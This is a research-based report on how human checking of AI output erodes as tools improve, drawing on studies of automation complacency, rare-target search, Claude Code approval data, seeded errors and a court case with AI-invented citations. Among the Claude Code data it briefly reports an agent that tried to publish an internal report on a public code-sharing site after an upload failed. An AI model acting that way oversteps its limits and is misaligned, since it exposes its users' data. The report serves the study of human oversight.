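Students who saw the correct answers adjusted to the AI's quality. The others showed no significant adjustment, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first two experiments, which used questions the students were unsure about, gave a similar result. When students saw the correct answers, an AI that was always right persuaded 95% of them on the last question, and one that was always wrong persuaded 61%. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

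In the second experiment, students who never saw the correct answers still rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally. So a manager who asks staff whether the tool seems reliable could hear some justified doubts from people who accept its output anyway.

People relied heavily on the AI from the first question, and their reliance fell mainly when they saw evidence of errors. This is the reverse of supervising new staff, who are trusted more as they prove reliable, so a firm can't expect people to start out cautious on their own. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record made a large difference for GPT-5 (90%, against 55% after a mixed record) but no significant difference for the human advisers (51% against 45%).

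The experiments are an extreme case. Most participants were students, the questions were tricky enough that people got about half wrong, and the AI argued for false answers by design. Real tools err less often, which makes learning from experience even harder. At an error rate of 2%, a clerk who found out whether each note was correct would see about one error in every 50 notes.

The accounts team should therefore keep logging outcomes after the trial and add the tool's stated confidence to each entry. Complaints from suppliers will reveal some errors but few overpayments, so the team also has to check a random sample of notes, including those with high confidence. Grouping the entries by confidence will show whether the tool's scores are more like tool A's or tool B's.

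The people who approve the notes should see these results soon after their decisions, since the students who adjusted had learned the correct answer straight after each question. But accurate feedback can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The students most easily talked out of a correct answer had just seen the AI get four questions right. Similarly, if the log shows that a tool is usually right, clerks will more readily accept its next note, including the occasional wrong one.

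## Why checking weakens as the record improves

A clerk who accepts notes more readily because the log looks good will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. If the catch rate falls far enough, more errors can get through with a better tool than with a worse one.

### Fewer errors made, more errors missed

Suppose the accounts team's tool starts with an error rate of 10%, and the clerks catch 80% of its errors. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 3%. By then the clerks are used to accurate notes, and they catch only 20% of the errors.

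| | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Errors in the log, p × d | Escaped errors, p × (1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8% (32 a week) | 2% (8 a week) |
| Later | 3% | 20% | 0.6% (2.4 a week) | 2.4% (9.6 a week) |

The tool makes less than a third as many errors as before, but the firm now acts on more of them.

More errors will escape than at the start only if the clerks' catch rate falls a long way. With an error rate of 3%, they would have to catch less than a third of the errors. Once the error rate is below 2%, fewer errors will escape than at the start even if nobody checks anything. The risk is greatest for a tool that has improved a good deal but still makes a mistake every few dozen invoices.

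The problem doesn't show in the log because the log contains only the errors that someone found. In this example the logged rate falls to about a thirteenth of its earlier level. A log showing 0.6% could equally come from a tool with an error rate of 0.75% and clerks who catch 80% of its errors. That tool would let through less than one error a week, a sixteenth as many as the tool in the example, but nobody could tell from the log which tool they had.

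This creates a feedback loop. A manager who believes the error rate is 0.6% may give the clerks less time for checking. If they then catch only 10% of errors, the log will show an error rate of 0.3% and the tool will seem to have improved again, even though escaped errors have risen to nearly 11 a week.

The clerks' own experience also weakens their checking. Someone who checks 80 notes a day and catches 80% of the errors will find six or seven a day when the error rate is 10%. At 1%, the same person working with the same care will find about three a week, and nearly every check will seem unnecessary. Researchers have variously suggested that the clerk's attention may then drift to other work, that the clerk may start to need a stronger reason to call a note wrong, or that the clerk may decide careful reading isn't worth the effort.

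### Watching a machine while doing something else

The evidence on attention began with a flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

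After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. This difference appeared only when they had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or varied.

This experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, though it is often cited as showing that people neglect good automation. The steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the result suggests that people look less when the automation's performance never changes, and a mediocre tool might have that effect too. In some later experiments on the level of reliability, people monitored worse as the automation got better, while in others they adapted almost as well as they could have.

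The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. According to the review, automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it. So the accounts team can't solve the problem just by giving the checks to its most experienced clerk, especially if that clerk also has to answer the phone while checking.

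### Looking for something that is rarely there

A failure in a flight simulation may last only moments, but an approval note stays on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between older vigilance experiments, which used brief signals, and medical screening, where the image stays in view. Screeners are also looking for something rare. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

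Wolfe and colleagues found that people are much more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in a tenth of cases or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them. Training doesn't remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

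People might miss rare targets because they see less well or because they need more convincing. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they say a target is there.

Suppose each note arouses some level of suspicion in a clerk, averaging 0 for sound notes and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A clerk who questions every note above level 1 will catch 84% of the errors and also question 16% of the sound notes. If the clerk questions only notes above level 2, those figures fall to 50% and 2%. The clerk still reads invoices just as well, so sensitivity hasn't changed.

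Most of the effect seems to come from the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they answer "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches for a rare target and searches for one present about half the time. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable change in sensitivity, their ability to tell whether a target was there. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

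Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations may overlap, because a clerk whose mind wanders while approving notes will question fewer of them, whether sound or wrong. To an observer, that would look partly like a stricter criterion for questioning them.

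Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn not to expect one. In a task of spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes did the reverse, counting more things as targets as real ones became rarer.

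In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students adjusted to an AI's quality only when they saw the correct answers. But seeing the correct answer after each of several hundred mostly sound notes could make a clerk on the accounts team slower to suspect the next one. In the meta-analysis, summaries given after a block of cases did not have this effect, though all the evidence on them came from a single publication.

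These experiments probably exaggerate the effect in an office. Most compared targets present in 2% to 5% of cases with targets present in about half, and no firm would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in target frequency. If that also holds when targets are rare, improving a tool from a 10% error rate to 3% would produce a shift of about 0.4, roughly a fifth of the average effect. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to cut a team's catch rate from 80% to 20%, though it could add to the effects of distraction and reduced effort.

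### The effort a good tool saves

Economists would expect people to put less effort into checking a better tool even if their attention never wandered. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models someone deciding whether to hire a candidate. An AI tool gives a signal about how good the candidate is. The person can act on the signal alone or study the case, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer.

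Let C be that effort, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The person studies the case only if the chance that the candidate is good, given the tool's signal, lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the person is sure enough to skip the work. A more precise tool produces fewer doubtful cases, so the person studies fewer and misses the errors the tool makes when its signal looks clear.

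The next table applies the model's equations to a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Cases the person studies | Accuracy of the final decisions | Accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 89% | 98.5% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% | 0.96 |

Accuracy falls as the tool improves from useless to fairly good, then recovers as it approaches perfection. This dip is Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result. But the values in the last column increase with every row, so a better tool is always worth having in this example once effort is taken into account.

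The model also implies that people who underrate the tool make better decisions, because they study more cases and studying never misleads them. Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic version would let careful people make mistakes, and such mistakes mattered a great deal in his experiment.

He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, with a bonus for accuracy, to review 44 job applications each. For each application, they judged whether the person was good enough at mathematics to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions told recruiters roughly how accurate their tool was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and only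 the last 32 counted.

These are the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, calculated by adding Dell'Acqua's reported effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy score including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% tool | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% tool | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
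| Perfect tool | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the stronger one. This was the clearest difference between the groups, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not open significantly more sections, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two imperfect tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The abstract claims that recruiters with the better tool were less accurate, but that depends on the score that includes confidence, where the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The weaker tool's advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to disagree with it.

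Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the same percentages of correct decisions from Dell'Acqua's results but draws a different lesson. Recruiters with the stronger tool would have scored 85% if they had accepted everything it recommended, but overruling it brought their score down to 74%. Recruiters with the weaker tool added almost nothing to the 75% it would have scored alone. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

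The results for the perfect tool support his argument. The tool made no mistakes, and its users read that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still got 15% of their decisions wrong. So the recruiters as a group relied too little on good advice, even though they spent less time on each application when the tool was better. In the paper's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Collins quotes a passage from *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick says they made worse ones.

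Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions also said that one tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording might have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Collins is more confident about the results on time and effort, which seems right.

His advice to remove people suits tasks where they can do no better than guess. The recruiters were inferring mathematical ability from a CV, and the tool did so more accurately. But a clerk who doubts an amount can read it off the invoice and be almost certain of the answer. Careful checking improves the result there, so the firm gets worse results when a good tool leads people to check less carefully.

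A more reliable tool doesn't usually make the combined result of person and tool worse. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, tested people with decision aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People performed better with the 85% and 96% aids than with the 60% aid, but they also fell further short of the best performance possible with those aids.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

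*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study that directly measured how often programmers catch a dangerous command. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. In the study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a specially built environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval request. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

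The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943. A human check may therefore add very little to an automated one if the person is approving requests out of habit.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. This resembles the flight simulation, where detection got worse after about 20 minutes. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the people who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

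There are other reasons to treat the 13.6% figure with caution. Anthropic published it while announcing that the automated check would become the default for many customers, so a low human score suited the company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, whereas people protecting their employer's data might have read more carefully. On the other hand, a plainly dangerous command ought to be easier to notice than a wrong due date.

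The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check or the testers stopped in this study. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's finding that real users approve 97% of requests can't replace it, because most of those requests are probably safe.

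The study is still direct evidence that people can let most planted hazards through when the surrounding requests are routine. Its testers caught an even smaller share than the 20% in the invoice example, a rate that may have looked unreasonably low.

### When checking less is the right decision

Some researchers object to calling any of this complacency. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, was among those who argued that a sensible person should look less often at a system that rarely fails. Watching the system takes attention away from other work, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

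*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation with one automated task. It calculates the best way to divide attention among the tasks and penalizes departures from it. Applied to results from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. The model doesn't fully support Moray's argument either. In this simulation, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone was no reason to monitor it less.

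For the accounts team, the best amount of checking depends on the error rate. Suppose the tool is wrong 3% of the time, and a clerk can do either a full $5 check, which catches 80% of errors, or a quick $1 check, which catches 20%. The table shows the average cost per invoice, including the cost of missed errors.

| Invoice | No check | Quick look | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $6.00 | $5.80 | $6.20 |
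| Large | $150 | $121 | $35 |

On ordinary invoices, a quick look is now slightly cheaper than either alternative. When the error rate was 10%, a full check was the best choice and cost $9 on average. A clerk who has switched to a quick look lets through more errors than before but has lowered the firm's total cost, so the increase in missed errors doesn't prove bad judgement.

On large invoices, the same change from a full check to a quick look costs $86 more per invoice, or $1,720 a week for the 20 that arrive. This gives a practical way to tell whether someone is checking less for good reasons or out of complacency. Someone with good reasons will still read the large invoices closely, while a complacent person's catch rate will fall on both kinds. A sensible checker will also become more careful after a change that could raise the error rate, such as a new version of the tool.

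A stricter criterion can likewise be sensible or not. In the clerk example, suspicion averages 0 for sound notes and 2 for wrong ones. If 3% of notes are wrong and missed errors and needless queries count equally, the clerk would make the fewest mistakes by questioning only notes above level 2.7. That would catch just 23% of the errors. But if a needless query costs $10 and a missed error $200, the best level is about 1.2, which catches 78%. A clerk who is as embarrassed by a needless query to a supplier as by a missed error could therefore reason consistently and still catch far too few errors.

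The clerk may also be saving effort at the firm's expense. Even a clerk who wants to do what is best for the firm needs to know the tool's real error rate. If the only evidence is a log of caught errors, the clerk in the example will put the error rate at 0.6% instead of 3% and conclude that a full check of an ordinary invoice saves 96 cents on average, when it would save $4.80.

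## Signs at work that checking has weakened

A short log of caught errors can result from careless checking, so a manager also needs other records, such as how often people approve the tool's output, how long they spend checking it, what they change, and which mistakes are found later. Patterns in these records can have innocent or worrying explanations, so the manager needs something to compare them with.

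Asking reviewers whether they still check the AI's work is a poor way to find out. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who use generative AI. Most said they alone controlled hiring decisions. But one of them passed candidates approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly", and still felt in control because she was the one responsible. Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her AI filter had removed.

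### Approvals and changes

The approval rate rises when people become complacent, but also when the tool improves. A team can use its trial results to estimate how many errors its reviewers should catch. If the accounts team's trial found an error rate of 2% and its clerks catch 80% of errors, they should send back about 26 of the 1,600 notes they see in four weeks. If they send back only three, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the tool has become much more accurate or the clerks are missing about nine errors in ten.

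Comparing clerks with each other helps to show whether the tool has improved or checking has weakened, since a better tool would reduce errors for all of them. Suppose two clerks each receive a random half of the notes, and one rejects 12 while the other rejects two. If both were equally likely to reject a note, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The difference doesn't show which clerk is right, because the first may be rejecting sound notes. Someone needs to reread the rejected notes and a sample of the approved ones.

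An approval required by the software is especially weak evidence of a check. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for reviewing research literature that stops at set points until a person makes a decision. After a short time with it, 22 of 63 people said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. They may not act on this, but if they did, the system would still record a human decision at every checkpoint.

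The share of outputs that people change is similarly ambiguous. It may fall because reviewers have stopped reading, because the tool has improved, or because someone has fixed an instruction that used to make the same correction necessary every day. A high share can also be falsely reassuring, since a clerk who rewords the opening of 60 notes a week may never compare an amount with an invoice. The team should therefore count changes to amounts, dates and suppliers separately from changes to wording.

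### Time spent on each review

If a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, a $5 review lasts six minutes. If the typical review now takes one minute, the clerk is probably only glancing at each note, whatever the written procedure requires. But a clerk who has seen hundreds of invoices from one supplier may know where the total is and need much less time. Software timers can also be wrong, because they count a note left open over lunch as a long review and may miss checking done on paper.

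Managers learn more from review time when they compare it with the length of the output. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 1,500-word report takes six minutes, so someone who approves it in 40 seconds has not read it all. If people take about a minute whether a report is two pages long or ten, they are probably reading only part of the longer ones. That may be sensible if the important figures are always on the first page.

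AI tools can easily produce more than people will read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction. That would take almost ten minutes to read. It wrote about 3,200 words per instruction for expert users and 600 for novices. Much of this output may not need reading line by line, especially if the user can run and test the program, so a short review of code is less worrying when there is a record of the tests.

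Long reviews aren't necessarily good ones. In Dell'Acqua's hiring experiment, the group that took longest over each application did not open significantly more of its sections. Recording whether the reviewer opened the source would help. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues gave hiring managers AI summaries of job interviews. The full transcripts were available, but he said "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them." If the accounts team's software can record when a clerk opens an invoice, the team can find notes that the clerk approved without opening the invoice, which almost certainly went unchecked.

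### Errors that other people find

A mistake found by a supplier, customer or auditor is one that checking missed. Counting these mistakes can also put an upper limit on the share of errors that checking catches. Suppose the clerks caught 12 errors in March's notes, and other people later found 8 more. The clerks caught at most 12 of 20 errors, or 60%. The true share is probably lower, because some errors are never found. The team should group errors by the date the note was approved, since a complaint in June may concern a note from March.

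Late discoveries can rise without any weakening in checking if the firm is processing more invoices or a new auditor is looking harder. A fall is even weaker evidence that checking has improved, because suppliers have little reason to report an overpayment.

The position of a missed error can suggest how carefully people are checking. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-generated scoring guide for candidates without reviewing it. Item seven should not have been there, but nobody noticed until the team wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it. By then it had affected the rankings. The director said the bad item was neither the first nor the last on the list. One case proves little, but if a team keeps finding errors late and in the middle of long documents, people are probably skimming.

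### What a coding agent's records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users let an AI agent work without manual approval more often. Manual approval was the default, but users could choose to have everything approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

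Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and intervening when something needs redirecting.

That interpretation is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. A newcomer can stop a bad command by refusing permission, whereas someone using auto-approval has to interrupt. A fair comparison would count both refusals and interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

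Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32%, according to Claude's own classification. They interrupted another 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

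The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. The comparison with newcomers is partly between enthusiasts and everyone else, so it doesn't show that a typical user's habits would change as much.

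Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So fewer interventions can mean that people have less to correct.

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This could be a good use of attention, because one plan may cover dozens of commands, and an error in it can waste all the work that follows. Most single commands are probably safe, and many mistakes can be undone. In the February report's separate sample of actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

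But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot errors. A good plan also doesn't prevent a dangerous step that wasn't in it. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had read only the plan would have had no reason to expect this attempt, which an automated check blocked.

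The experiment in which paid testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands suggests that many people don't read individual requests carefully. Focusing on plans therefore makes sense only if something else guards against dangerous commands. Otherwise, the high approval rate looks more like neglect, even if each user has a good reason for wanting fewer interruptions.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer require approval. In the same data, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. About half of active command-line users had created a rule letting some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules broad enough to permit almost anything. An accounts manager should likewise count any notes that pass under a standing rule, such as automatic approval for a familiar supplier. If the review records omit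 these notes, checking may look much more common than it is.

### Whether people check less over time

Coding records suggest that people grant an agent more freedom as they gain experience, but surveys of the general public don't show a steady rise in reliance. In Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a panel of Americans answered questions about their favourite AI system six times from late 2024 to mid-2025. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434. *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, which appears to describe the same ten-month study, reports that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or tell it personal information. The decline was strongest for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed relatively stable.

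This is good evidence against the idea that familiarity always increases reliance, but it is weaker evidence about checking, because someone might give AI fewer tasks and check the remaining ones less carefully. More than half the panel had left by the last survey, and those who stayed may have had different views from those who left. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, apparently the final questionnaire, includes questions for people who still didn't use AI. If the averages include their answers, those averages partly reflect people who had no AI output to check.

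Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions whether trust reduces checking. He surveyed 153 people, about 70% of them students and most of them daily chatbot users. They reported how much they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. There was almost no linear relationship between the two (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About two-thirds said they double-checked. Pyae concludes that checking can be a routine, like proofreading, which people follow even when they trust the source.

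The result depends somewhat on five participants who gave the same answer to every scaled question, which makes trust and checking appear to rise together. Without these participants, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This is still not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a modest tendency for people to check less when they trust more.

Pyae also asked about trust in general, while in the survey by Lee and colleagues, less critical thinking went with confidence in AI for a particular task, so the two surveys don't conflict. Neither involved watching people check anything, and Pyae's single survey can't show whether someone who double-checks now will still do so in a year.

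People may also keep trying to check but find it harder. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has made verifying an answer, rather than finding one, the hard part of solving problems. The study surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 48% of answers were correct, but participants' belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

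The gap is large enough to matter, but the study can't show that AI was widening it. There was no comparison group, and people joined and left between surveys. The accuracy figures of 95% and 48% compare the easiest problem with the hardest, so they don't show a decline over time. With only 23 people, the true rate behind the 48% could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. Participants rated their own ability to prove an answer correct, and nobody tested it.

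None of these studies tracked the same workers' catch rate over several months. They give a manager reason to doubt that checking inevitably weakens, but they don't show that a particular team is still checking well.

### When the checker can no longer do the work

A reviewer who pays full attention can still miss errors. Someone who has stopped matching invoices to orders may forget which differences matter, and a junior who started with the AI tool may never have learned. This problem may not show up in time records, because the reviewer still spends the expected time on each item.

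The best-known measurement of such skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

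The main objection is that other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been more tired or rushed, since the total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the earlier rate. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

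Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, which would be a change in attention rather than ability. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI regularly and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. The Polish result justifies running that test, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose.

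The recruiters described several problems that people call deskilling. Some had become reluctant to do work they could still do, such as reading full CVs. One used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand and said, "really, I'm just reading from a prompter." A recruiter with a year's experience worried about becoming unable to do her job without ChatGPT. But another learned to write spreadsheet formulas because ChatGPT explained them to her. Surati and colleagues think the risk is greatest for junior recruiters. They did not test anyone's skills, and only 19 of the 560 people they first contacted took part, so the interviews show how skill loss might happen but can't establish how common it is.

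Knowing the work seems to help people direct an AI tool and recover from its mistakes. In Anthropic's coding data, when sessions ran into trouble, 15% of those with users rated as experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. "Expert" meant someone who understood the task, not necessarily a trained programmer. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude, so the way Anthropic measured the relationship may explain part of it.

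Firms may also be removing the work through which people learn. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of the American workers surveyed said AI now does all or mostly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common example, at 7.1%. The survey does not measure the effect on learning, but if the coworker was a junior employee, the firm may save money now and have fewer people able to judge the analysis in five years.

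A manager can tell lost skill from lost attention by asking a reviewer to do some of the work without the tool. If a clerk processes 30 old invoices correctly but misses similar errors in the tool's notes, the clerk is probably not paying enough attention or doesn't have enough time. If the clerk gets the old invoices wrong, more time for checking won't help much without training.

### An unchecked brief in a California case

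In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a California federal court, lawyers submitted false citations that a quick search would have exposed. According to a 2025 order by the special master, whom the court had appointed to handle pretrial disputes, a lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms used several AI tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at the other firm, who copied its legal research into the brief. They didn't know he had used AI and didn't ask.

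The lawyer who produced the outline sent it without looking up each cited decision to confirm that it existed and supported the argument. The lawyers who received it also skipped this basic check before filing the brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

The special master found the problem when he tried to read the cases, some of which had initially persuaded him. When he asked about two citations, the lawyers removed those and submitted a revised brief that still contained other invented material. He learned the full extent only after demanding a detailed explanation. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100.

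After someone outside the team finds an error, a manager should look at whether the team has checked everything else from the same source. The lawyers in this case corrected the reported mistakes without doing that, so their revised brief was a second warning. At two minutes each, looking up all 27 citations would have taken less than an hour. The case isn't evidence of a decline, because it doesn't show that these lawyers had checked more carefully in the past.

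## Keeping human checks effective

If a manager suspects that clerks are missing errors, it makes sense to first measure their catch rate, the share of errors they find. Without that measurement, the manager can't tell whether asking them to be more careful has worked. Every other remedy takes time or money, so the team needs to know how much it improves the catch rate.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real outputs. Suppose a manager plants 40 wrong notes among a week's 400 real ones, and the clerks find 26 of them. Their catch rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. In the same week they find 13 real errors. If they are as good at finding real errors as planted ones, those 13 are 65% of the total, so the tool made about

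13 ÷ 0.65 = 20 errors,

an error rate of 5%. The log shows only 3.25%, and about seven errors escaped.

Forty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so there could be between 17 and 26 real errors. But the estimate can still distinguish clerks who catch 20% of a worse tool's errors from clerks who catch 80% of a better tool's, even when their logs look the same. The first group would find about 8 of the 40 seeded errors, and the second about 32.

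Airports widely use this method, called threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was projected. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again with the projected image removed. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned similar suggestions for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

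*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that seeds measure real detection skill. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. A projected-threat score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

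The officers found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected threats. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on projected threats to detect 90% of real ones. The same problem would make the accounts team's estimate too low. If the clerks catch 65% of seeded errors but only 50% of real ones, the 13 real errors they found imply a total of 26, not 20.

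Seeds should therefore resemble real errors as closely as possible. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who see enough of these may learn to look for the fakes instead of the weapons. A clerk could learn the same habit from seeds with absurd totals. The team could make better seeds from the tool's actual mistakes, but shouldn't take them all from the log, which contains only mistakes that somebody caught. Errors that suppliers and auditors found later are likely to be harder to spot.

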